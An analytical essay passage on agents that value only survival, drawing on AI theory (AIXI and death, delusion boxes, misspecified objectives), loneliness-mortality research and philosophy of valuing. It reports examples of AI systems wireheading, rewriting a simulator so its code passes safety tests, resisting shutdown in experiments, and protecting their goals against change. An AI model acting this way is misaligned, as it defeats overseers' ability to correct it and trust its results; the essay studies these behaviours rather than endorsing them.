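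An unlimited horizon can also leave an agent with no best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can collect a reward only once, and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It gets 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, so waiting one more step is always better, but if it waits for ever, it gets nothing. A survival-only agent would be in a similar position if it were offered any finite number of years it named. The paper shows that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. Altman's discounted sum meets this condition. At a discount of 1% a year, even endless life is worth only as much as 99 undiscounted years, so the agent will not risk everything for a tiny chance of it.

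### Where death stands on the scale

An agent that adds up rewards over time also needs a value for being dead. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to what it will receive next can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since a dead agent receives nothing. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program in the zero, because after death there are no further rewards to add.

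With death fixed at 0, the sign of the other rewards determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Suppose an agent that knows its environment gets 0.9 for a pleasant step and 0.2 for a dull one. Both are better than 0, so it avoids certain death. If its designers subtract 1 from each of these rewards, the pleasant step scores −0.1 and the dull one −0.8. The agent still prefers the pleasant step, but both are now worse than 0, so it will choose to die if any action leads to certain death. Adding a constant to a utility function leaves an agent's preferences unchanged only if the constant is added to every outcome, and here death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, but they warn that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

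In this framework, a survival-only agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. If the reward were −1, the agent would still care only about whether it was alive, but it would seek death.

Positive rewards don't make an agent value only survival, even if they make it avoid certain death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a perilous one gives a reward of 2, but with an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the perilous action's reward were 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step, whereas an agent that valued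 only survival would refuse however large the reward.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability stands for death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

### What the agent learns about danger

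Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments a survival agent will stop exploring, even though understanding its surroundings can help it avoid dangers. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that its environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again, so it doesn't find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful. The care-home planner could make the same mistake by banning visits after an outbreak and never learning that a vaccine had made them safe. The mistake isn't limited to survival agents, since Ring and Orseau use a method of proof that Orseau had earlier applied to AIXI, which seeks reward.

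An agent can also become too bold. Suppose the creature under option A doesn't know its risk, and at first thinks a risk of 1% a year and no risk at all are equally likely. After it has lived a hundred years, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of the 1% risk to 27%, and after three hundred years to about 5%. Its reasoning is correct, but only its own death could prove the danger real, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove a similar result for AIXI, showing that the more risk it survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, whatever the true risk. This confidence covers only what it actually does, so if it has always stayed back from a cliff, it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

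The planner doesn't share this blind spot, because it watches over other people. When residents die, it is still there to count them.

### Survival as an end and as a means

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that wants reward, a number between 0 and 1 that comes with each observation, and has no final interest in surviving. They give it a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations before receiving them. Once the agent is confident enough that it has the box, it sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. (If it expected a reward of 0.6 a step without the box, 71% confidence would be enough.) It then has nothing left to gain, and it can lose its reward only if something changes its program.

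Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeker's best policy, like the survival agent's, is therefore to keep its original code. Their argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment and still receives true information alongside the false reward, so it can see threats coming. It also assumes that the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that sets the box to zero. This last condition matters because if the replacement program kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by the change, but the survival agent would. Ring and Orseau present their reasoning as "arguments" rather than proofs, and they assume, without showing it, that an agent still learning about its environment would come to behave in the same way.

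The equivalence doesn't hold for every aim. They argue that an agent that wants to predict its observations would behave much like a survival agent, but would face a dilemma. It can predict perfectly by using the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, which blinds it to danger, or it can watch for danger and make mistakes. An agent that seeks knowledge has to stay intact to learn, but that alone teaches it nothing, so it avoids constant use of the box and keeps investigating the world.

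Where the equivalence holds, ordinary observation can't show whether survival is the agent's final aim. The reward-seeker already has as much reward as it can get, so no offer can tempt it as the last piece would tempt the collector. Both it and the survival agent would turn down money, company or a cure for cancer if accepting put their code at risk. An experimenter could tell them apart only by offering to replace the agent's program with one that kept the reward at 1.

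Researchers who test AI models for self-preservation face a similar difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment on 16 models in which some models resisted shutdown. The models sometimes justified their resistance by citing their value to the organisation, but the scenarios made harmful action the only way to preserve their goals, so they may just have been solving the problem they were given. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. That is plausible, but the review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

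Altman tries to identify an agent's motive, not just its behaviour, with a detector that encodes the agent's record in a statistical model and measures how closely the parts of the model depend on each other. He reports that in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares, it perfectly separated agents that sought survival for its own sake from agents that sought it as a means to reward. The measured difference between the two kinds of agent almost vanished on a grid of 50 by 50, and the detector failed in a different environment without retraining. It also misclassified between 40% and 75% of agents that merely imitated a survival-seeker. Even the success on the small grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector's only input is a record of what each agent did and received, including its reward and its distance from the goal. The two kinds of agent must therefore have left different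 records.

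## What happens to everything that carries zero weight

So far the care-home planner has had to choose between two policies. If it must also divide a budget, its choices determine how much the residents get of each good that it gives zero weight.

### Dividing a budget between safety and warmth

Suppose the planner has £100,000 a year to spend on safety (night nurses, handrails, infection control) and heating. It gives warmth zero weight, but cold rooms kill some residents. If it spends x thousand pounds on safety and y thousand on heating, suppose that it saves

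0.8√x + 0.6√y

lives a year. These numbers are invented, and the square roots mean that each further £1,000 saves less than the one before.

If the last £1,000 of heating saves fewer lives than the same money would save on safety, the planner moves it to safety, and if it saves more, the planner moves money the other way. It stops when a little more money would save the same number of lives in either use. In general, if S is the expected number of survivors, this condition is ∂S/∂x = ∂S/∂y. Here it becomes

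0.4/√x = 0.3/√y,

and since x + y = 100, the planner spends £64,000 on safety and £36,000 on heating. It saves ten lives a year, and another £1,000 in either use would save about 0.05 of a life.

The planner therefore spends more than a third of its budget on a good of zero weight. Such a good can still have a derived price, which is the worth it has to an agent because it affects survival. The derived price of the last £1,000 of heating is 0.05 of a life. If live music has no effect on survival, its derived price is zero, and the planner spends nothing on it however large the budget grows.

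The troubled manager also cares about warmth for its own sake. Suppose she counts the comfort from each £1,000 of heating as worth a hundredth of a life. Her condition is then 0.4/√x = 0.3/√y + 0.01, so she spends about £45,800 on heating, almost £10,000 more than the planner, and loses one more life every twenty years. Such a small weight can move this much money because, at the planner's division, the next pound would save as many lives in either use, so the first transfers lose very few. The planner still refuses to move even £1,000 from safety to heating, which would lose one life in about 1,800 years.

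A positive weight can also make almost no difference, as with the planner that valued visits very slightly. A manager who gave warmth no weight of its own but counted spending m thousand pounds a year on music as worth 0.02√m lives would spend only about £40 a year on it.

### Variables left out of an objective

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he writes, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

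Russell's "often" allows for exceptions. The planner sets music to zero but keeps heating at a moderate level because heating affects survival. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's claim is less obvious if the variables in the objective only have to reach plausible values. A planner that only needs a survival rate above 93% could leave the visits alone. But a planner that minimised yearly variation in the number of survivors would have a reason to control everything that caused variation, including the visitors.

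In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when leaving something out of an objective does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so she eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. A robot changes the world for her, but its objective includes only some of the attributes. It raises its score step by step until it is as close as it can get to the maximum.

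Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This is what happens to music in the care home. They note that such a state need not be bad for the person, and some residents might not mind the silence.

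Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the result must be bad. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good for the person as u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, an attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any u, however low, the person eventually ends up at u or below, whatever incomplete objective the robot has and however it pursues it.

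The proof uses the same exchange of resources. If the set is compact, one of its states scores highest on the robot's objective. But the robot can beat that score by taking a little more from an unmentioned attribute, so its best states must lie outside the set, where the person's utility is below u.

The first condition can fail. If someone values tea and coffee equally, however much she has of each, and a robot can always turn a cup of one into a cup of the other, the robot could turn all her tea into coffee without making her worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if resources spent on an attribute bring less and less utility as the attribute grows. They call the utility gained per unit of resources the attribute's "sensitivity". When the person is as well off as possible, all sensitivities are equal, which generalizes the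 manager's budget condition.

The model's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The sum of the squares can't exceed 100, so their utility is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement and the other two fall to 0, it gets about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. The designers' utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

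The theorem doesn't apply to everything the planner omits. It assumes that more of any attribute always uses resources that could have raised another. That is true of music, but when the home is cold, more heating also raises survival. The planner would therefore cut a £50,000 heating budget to £36,000 but no further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the harm. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. It could then raise its score only by making the person better off, but it is hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective to mention whichever attributes have the highest sensitivities at the time. This works for a while if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't stop her from revising its objective.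 In the care home, an inspector might rewrite the planner's instructions whenever the residents have become too lonely.

### How much an objective has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that may include everything and still rank outcomes wrongly. In one example, a software agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It also rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, and it does much more damage than an incompetent agent would have done.

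They prove a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain about its designer's preferences:

bits required ≥ D/p.

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The designer needs something like a list of 1/p safe outcomes, because any single one may turn out to be unattainable.

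The bound can be large or small depending on these quantities. Suppose that a utility of 0.5 counts as safe, that pursuing an arbitrary objective would give at most about 0.001, and that p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits and the bound is four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and multiplying that by millions or billions. Their formula gives a total that large only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

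The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences are more predictable than this. Anyone who knows that residents dislike being alone in March can guess how they will feel in April. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the proof to clusters of outcomes, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same value but the values of different clusters are unrelated. They argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help much, because a whole cluster may be as hard to attain as any one of its members. They leave more realistic kinds to later work.

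Another of their results, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some objective of that size does better than acting without information, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The result shows that a suitable objective and strength of optimisation exist, but a designer would still have to find them.

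### The derived price of company

Company affects survival, as heating does, so love counts for something with the planner. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. The participants' average age at the start was 64, and on average 29% of them died during a study. People with stronger social relationships had 1.5 times the odds of surviving (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.59).

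If half the people in a typical study had strong relationships, odds of survival 1.5 times as high would mean that about 75% of them survived, compared with 67% of the rest, which is a smaller difference than a 50% higher chance of survival. The odds ratio depended on what the researchers measured. It was 1.91 for complex measures of how far a person took part in social life, 1.45 for feeling less lonely, and 1.19 for simply living with other people, where the confidence interval included no effect.

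Later estimates are mostly smaller. A 2023 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Loneliness without an epidemic*, covered 90 studies and 2.2 million people. Social isolation was associated with a 32% higher risk of death and loneliness with a 14% higher risk. In *Social Isolation and Mortality in Older Adults in Sweden*, Wolde and Jonasson (2025) followed 36,490 people aged 56 to 95 and found that the most isolated had a 17% higher death rate than the least isolated (interval 9% to 27%).

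These differences don't show how many deaths isolation causes. The World Health Organization estimates that 871,000 deaths a year are connected with loneliness. The plain-language summary of WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) describes loneliness as "leading to" these deaths, but WHO's news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes it only as "linked to" them. "Linked to" is the more careful wording, because illness can also make people lonely, and poverty can cause both.

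*Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compares matched groups of adults with and without a diagnosis of loneliness. After one year, 4.4% of the lonely group and 3.0% of the other group had died. After five years the figures were 11.3% and 9.7%, so nearly all of the gap had opened in the first year. This could be because some of the lonely people were already seriously ill, although loneliness might also do most of its harm quickly.

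*Social isolation and loneliness and mortality among cancer survivors* shows how hard it is to separate causes. Highly isolated survivors had a 56% higher death rate before full adjustment for income, habits and health, and a 21% higher rate after it. The association between loneliness and death from all causes was no longer statistically significant after full adjustment. But adjustment can remove too much. If isolation makes people smoke more and they die of smoking, adjusting for smoking hides isolation's contribution to their deaths.

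Holt-Lunstad and colleagues argue that illness can't explain the whole association between relationships and survival, because most of their studies began with community samples and the association didn't depend on people's health at the start. This is some evidence that relationships prolong life. However, they left out studies that measured only support provided as part of an experiment, such as a support group, and they mention "disappointing clinical trials" in the earlier literature. Their figures are therefore little help in estimating how much longer a lonely person would live if someone arranged company for her.

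### The planner restores the visits

The planner originally expected 12 deaths a year with visits and 11 without them. Suppose these figures allowed for infections but ignored the effects of isolation. If the ban raised the death rate by 17%, as in the Swedish comparison, about 12.9 residents would die each year without visits, and the planner would allow visits again. It would do so for any increase above about 9%, the bottom of the Swedish interval. The actual increase could be smaller, since residents without visitors still have each other and the staff.

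On the 17% estimate, a year of visits saves about 1.9 lives through company and costs one through infection. The planner has the same reason to allow the visits as it has to buy heating oil, and this reason determines which visits it allows. If one visit a week gives residents most of the benefit, it allows one and refuses the second as soon as the extra infections outweigh the extra company. It might also turn away a son whose visits upset his mother, however much she wants to see him. (Holt-Lunstad and colleagues cite research linking bad relationships to higher mortality.)

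The derived value of visits also depends on what else is available. If a daily tablet prevented isolation from shortening life, visits would again affect survival only by spreading infections, and the planner would bring back the ban, even though the residents would miss their families as much as before.

Suppose, finally, that a resident has two days to live and nothing can change this. Seeing her daughter won't lengthen her life, and the daughter might infect someone else. The planner keeps the daughter out, as many institutions did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The manager may let her in because the mother wants to see her and they won't have another chance. The planner has no such reason, and it wouldn't have one even with better evidence about loneliness and mortality.

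### Selection without anyone who values survival

Goods can also disappear without anyone choosing survival as an aim. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people copying their minds into computers, where they can reproduce almost instantly. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules for efficiency, until the economy contains nothing conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive labour, because those who stop for music, friendship or play produce less and leave fewer copies.

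Suppose two kinds of digital agent each own half of an economy. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the second spends a little on music and conversation and grows by 9%. After a century, the second kind owns 29% of the economy, and after five centuries about 1%, even though its wealth has grown every year. Bostrom would count this as a disaster even if the second kind survived for ever, because the first kind would have taken resources that could have gone to more meaningful uses.

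Neither kind of agent needs to value survival or growth for this to happen. Bostrom points out that people today don't try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, more of them would donate to sperm and egg banks. Selection can favour whatever leaves the most copies even if no creature aims to do so. Success also doesn't make the winners better. He writes that if a plague killed every mammal, this would show that the plague was fitter, but not that the outcome was good.

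Music and play could survive selection if they had something like instrumental value. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may have helped our ancestors show off their health and intelligence, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it. But Bostrom doubts that this will protect such activities in future. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could check their abilities more easily than a poem could display them, which would remove the need for poetry as the tablet removed the need for the visits.

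Bostrom doesn't predict these scenarios, which depend on enjoyment being a competitive disadvantage. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it will be. If it is, he argues, society would have to change what succeeds to prevent them, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose its influence. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a nearly universal moral code with some means of enforcement.

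## What valuing something takes beyond preferring it

The proof that the care-home planner has a utility function relied only on the planner's preferences, so it applies equally to the clerk with the rulebook and to a doctor who makes exactly the same decisions. The clerk has no view about the residents, while the doctor believes that every resident's life is good, dreads outbreaks and grieves when someone dies. She cares about visits, warmth and music only as ways of keeping people alive. If the doctor values something and the clerk doesn't, valuing takes more than preferring, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes.

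### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says he just wants it. We might suggest that the mud is a symbol, that he enjoys the feel of it, or that he would like to have something of his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says philosophers have shown that people can want anything, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. She holds that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", a phrase quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009). He may be mistaken about the object, but what he sees in it must really be a form of good. A man who wrongly believes that mud will cure his rheumatism meets this condition, because relief from pain is good.

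She argues that we say what people want in order to make sense of what they do, and "I just want it" doesn't help us do that. If someone says "It's pleasant", we don't need to ask further why they want it. The doctor can give an answer of this kind, that it is good for the residents to be alive. We might still ask why she cares about nothing else, but not what she sees in their being alive. The clerk can say only that one figure is higher than another, or that he needs his wages. It makes sense to want wages, but then he wants money, not the residents' survival.

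Anscombe's condition is strict because it applies to wanting as well as valuing. Many philosophers reject it. According to Frey (2023), critics argue that people often act intentionally without seeing anything good in what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) raises a similar puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but presumably don't think of anything as good. If so, an animal can want to survive without meeting Anscombe's condition. This is a serious problem for a theory of wanting but a lesser one for a theory of valuing, because it isn't strange to say that a rat wants to live but doesn't value its life.

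Warren Quinn imagined a man whose desire is even harder to understand than that of the man with the mud. This man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought this disposition might explain why the man turns on a particular radio but couldn't give him even a weak reason to do so. In Quinn's view, a disposition can make an action sensible only if the agent also sees something good in the action or its result.

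Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree that the man has no reason to turn radios on. His behaviour is more than a reflex because it depends on his beliefs. He would enter a room if he believed there were radios in it, and stay out if he believed they were wired to explosives. But if he asked himself why he was spending his life like this, he would find nothing to be said for it. He could discover his disposition only by watching his own behaviour, and the bare fact that he tends to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. Smithies and Weiss hold that a person has a reason only if reflection would make it rational for him to believe that he has one, so they conclude that the radio man has none. Unlike Quinn, they trace this to a lack of feeling. They argue that the thought of a radio playing doesn't attract him and the thought of a silent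 one doesn't bother him, so he doesn't even desire to turn radios on.

Suppose the man is disposed to restart hearts instead. Whenever he sees that someone's heart has stopped, he tries to restart it, without feeling anything about the patient or thinking that it is good for her to live. Unlike with the radios, there is an excellent reason to do this, which comes from what her life is worth to her and to others. But he doesn't see that reason, so from his own point of view he has no more reason to act than he had with the radios. The clerk resembles him, while the doctor has both the evaluation that Quinn requires and the feeling that Smithies and Weiss require.

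The most widely held theory of desire supports the clerk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it equates desiring something with being disposed to take actions one believes likely to bring it about. Critics reply that the theory counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make him double-fault, and who becomes so nervous about it that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one.

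Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a desire is a state that disposes someone to act, and its strength depends on which things she would choose over others. In the other sense, people desire what genuinely attracts them, what they find appealing or look forward to. In an example Heathwood borrows, Lois is taking some children round a museum when she hears another visitor say that being eaten by a dinosaur would be horrible. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else she wants that day. Yet she feels no fear, and no relief when she reflects that dinosaurs are extinct.

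A desire of this kind could drive everything a survival-only agent does. It would be extremely strong as measured by the agent's choices, but would involve no feeling. Lois isn't such an agent, because she would be terrified if the dinosaur moved. On Smithies and Weiss's account, that disposition is enough for a desire, even while she is calm. The clerk lacks that disposition and would feel nothing even during an outbreak.

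### Judging and caring

Gary Watson distinguished wanting from valuing in his 1975 essay "Free Agency". He described a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but doesn't think doing so would be at all good. For Watson, a person's values are the considerations that, together with his beliefs about the facts, lead him to judge what he should do, all things considered. His motives are whatever moves him to act, and they may differ from his values.

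Watson was answering Harry Frankfurt, who had suggested that people identify with a desire when they have a further desire to act on it. But we can then ask whether they identify with the further desire. According to Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, this leads either to an infinite regress or to "arbitrary table-thumping". Watson appealed instead to values, which he didn't think were higher-order desires.

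On this account, an agent can pursue survival above everything without valuing it. A man of ninety might judge that nothing in his life is worth having any longer, yet still take his tablets every morning and be willing to give up anything he owned to avoid dying tonight. He regards this as a kind of animal panic and wishes it would stop. He has the preferences of a survival-only agent, but he doesn't value survival. The doctor's motives, in contrast, agree with her judgement. They may never have conflicted, because she has only one aim, but she can make the judgement without having experienced a conflict. The clerk has made no judgement about what is worth doing, only about what the rulebook requires.

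Watson later thought his first account too rationalistic, because someone can throw himself wholeheartedly into something he doesn't judge to be best. Frankfurt's work on caring leaves room for this. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he describes a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that he loses when it suffers and gains when it flourishes. Caring also has to last, whereas a desire can be momentary. In later work Frankfurt added that someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and would try to sustain the desire if it began to fade. He needn't think the thing is especially good. A father may know that his daughter is no more remarkable than other children and care about her no less.

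The man of ninety fails this test too, because he would be happy to lose his desire to live. But a competent planner passes too easily if the test requires only protecting the desire. Suppose someone offers the planner a pill that would make it stop caring whether residents live. It refuses, because a planner with a different aim would let more of them die. Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have those goals later. Nearly every agent therefore has an instrumental reason to protect its goals, whether or not it cares about them in Frankfurt's sense.

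A better test would offer the pill when nothing depends on it. Suppose the home closes and the residents move to another, where the planner can no longer help or harm them. Losing its concern for them would now cause no deaths. The clerk's office has no reason to refuse the pill, even if we grant that it has the aim. The doctor may refuse because she thinks it would be a kind of desertion to stop minding whether they live. If so, she cares about their survival in Frankfurt's sense. If she took the pill as readily as the clerk, we would have reason to doubt that she cared, however hard she had worked to keep them alive.

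### Does the doctor value the residents?

Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" combines several of these conditions. On his account, to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be open to a range of emotions about it, to experience those emotions as fitting, and to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action. On Mitchell-Yellin's similar account, a person who values something is disposed to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see reasons for responding this way, and to protect or promote it. He argues that such values are better suited than desires to explain what gives a person reason to go on living, though he doesn't claim that his account of valuing is the only correct one.

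The argument for requiring several conditions at once is that a person can meet any one of them without valuing the thing in question. Plenty of people believe opera is valuable, never go, and wouldn't be sorry if the local opera house closed. A smoker may crave a cigarette while thinking smoking worthless. Someone may treat his landlord's preferences as reasons to keep the noise down without valuing his landlord.

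The doctor seems to have everything on Scheffler's list. She believes that the residents' survival is good, her dread and grief seem to her the right response to the danger they are in, and a rise in infections gives her a reason to act. But she may not value the residents themselves. Somebody who valued Mrs Evans in Room 12 would treat her loneliness and her wish to see her daughter as reasons to act, even if the loneliness wasn't going to kill her. The doctor doesn't treat them as reasons. When Mrs Evans dies, the doctor grieves for her, but if another resident has unexpectedly recovered on the same day, she ranks the outcome no worse, because her ranking depends on how many residents are alive.

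Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues that we value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We love our children, respect strangers, admire a painting and use a hammer, and each of these ways of valuing has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. A woman who cultivates a friend only because he has a car is treating him as something to use, not just valuing him too little. Anderson also holds that most states of affairs are worth caring about only because the people, animals or other things in them are. For example, it makes sense to want Mrs Evans to be alive because one cares about her.

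The doctor instead starts from the state of affairs in which as many residents as possible are alive. If she loved Mrs Evans, she would want her to have a happy afternoon, and if she respected her, she would ask whether Mrs Evans wanted to risk an infection to see her daughter. But the doctor wants the happy afternoon only if it prolongs life, and asks only if asking does. So on Anderson's account, she neither loves nor respects the residents.

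She may still value something, because Anderson is describing how we ought to value different things, and people can value things in the wrong way. Someone who keeps a fine violin in a vault and never lets anyone play it has misunderstood what violins are for, but it is hard to deny that he values it. The doctor may be making a similar mistake about lives.

| Account | Condition | The clerk | The doctor |
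|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | Sees some form of good in what she wants | Fails | Meets it |
| Quinn | Sees something good in acting, beyond being disposed to act | Fails | Meets it |
| Watson | Judges the thing worth pursuing | Fails | Meets it |
| Frankfurt | Is invested in the thing and wants to go on caring | Fails | Meets it if she would mind losing her concern |
| Scheffler | Has the belief, the emotions and the perceived reasons together | Fails | Values the residents' survival, but probably not the residents |
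| Anderson | Responds in the way that suits the kind of thing it is | Fails | Doesn't love or respect the residents, but may value their survival badly |

These accounts rule the clerk out because his attitude to his single aim lacks something that valuing requires, and he would still fail if the rulebook gave him twenty aims to balance. The doctor also has a single aim, but none of the accounts rules her out for that reason alone.

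### Whether valuing requires sacrifice

Someone may object that the doctor passes too easily, because valuing one thing means being willing to give up something else for it. We rightly doubt a man who says he values his friends but has never gone to any trouble for them. The doctor does without visits, music and a warm building, and would do without her own company and comfort, but she gives all of these zero weight, so by her own standards she has lost nothing.

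A case of Heathwood's shows that giving something up is not the same as making a sacrifice. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full. Your craving lasts all evening, but you still prefer that your friend had the slice, because you think it was the right thing to do. Judged by your choice, you got what you most wanted, so it is hard to see what you sacrificed. Heathwood finds the sacrifice in the other sense of desire, since the slice attracted you and you went without it. If you had actually been full, you would have given up the same slice and sacrificed nothing.

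By this standard, the planner's ranking doesn't determine whether it makes sacrifices. An agent that gives a good zero weight ignores it when ranking options, but may still mind losing it. Suppose a nurse lives by the same priorities as the doctor and never lets company influence a choice, even to break a tie, but lies awake every night longing for it. Both rank their options as a survival-only agent would, but only the nurse makes a sacrifice, because only she misses company.

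It would be odd if the nurse's longing were what made her value survival. Suppose a widower has gradually lost interest in everything except his old dog. He sells his furniture to pay the vet and doesn't miss it. Ten years ago he would have missed it, so the sale would have been a sacrifice. If valuing required sacrifice, he would have stopped valuing the dog when he stopped caring about the furniture, even though his attitude to the dog hadn't changed. The requirement also rules out valuing only one thing, so using it to show that the survival-only agent values nothing would assume the conclusion.

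Besides, the doctor does have something to lose. If she has enough of a drug to save either two residents in the east wing or one in the west, she treats the two, and the third dies. She has given up one life to save two others, and she grieves for the person she couldn't save. This is a real loss to her, even though survival is the only thing at stake on either side of the choice.

An agent with a single aim can't show by its choices how much it values that aim. The troubled manager would accept four extra deaths a year for the sake of the visits, so we can compare how much the two matter to her. The planner has no second aim to compare with survival. Two people who cared only about the residents' survival would make the same choices, even if one was passionately devoted to it and the other had only a faint preference for it. Both would spend the whole budget on it and work through the night,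 because they would give money and sleep no weight against it. The suspicion about the man who never puts himself out for his friends is therefore reasonable when applied to ordinary people, who have other things to care about, but it doesn't apply to the doctor.

### Grass counters and other eccentrics

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would be surprised to meet him and would look for another explanation, such as a fear of other people that made him prefer lawns. But if we found no such explanation, Rawls's theory implies that counting grass is good for this man and should be central to his life.

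The man who counts grass has an aim at least as odd as the radio man's, and it takes more time, but he enjoys it. If he got no pleasure from counting and saw nothing good in it, he would be no different from the radio man. The radio man is therefore not evidence that strange or narrow aims can't be values. The doctor's aim is narrow but far less strange, and she has both a feeling for it and a view of why it is good.

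Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent anorexic is nearly the opposite of a survival-only agent. She would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive, she knows all the relevant facts, and her preferences are consistent. (The example has to be idealised because real patients may endorse their own pursuit of thinness, but the illness can also affect their judgement.) One can think her choice terrible without finding a contradiction in it. If she values thinness, then a person can value something while putting it before everything else, including their own life, and it is hard to see why an agent that puts survival first could not value survival in the same way.

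In a 2009 paper, Sharon Street calls people like these "ideally coherent eccentrics" and defends them. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own evaluative attitudes, so an eccentric whose attitudes fit together has reasons that the rest of us lack. She thinks the examples seem absurd partly because philosophers describe them too briefly for anyone to imagine what such a person would be like.

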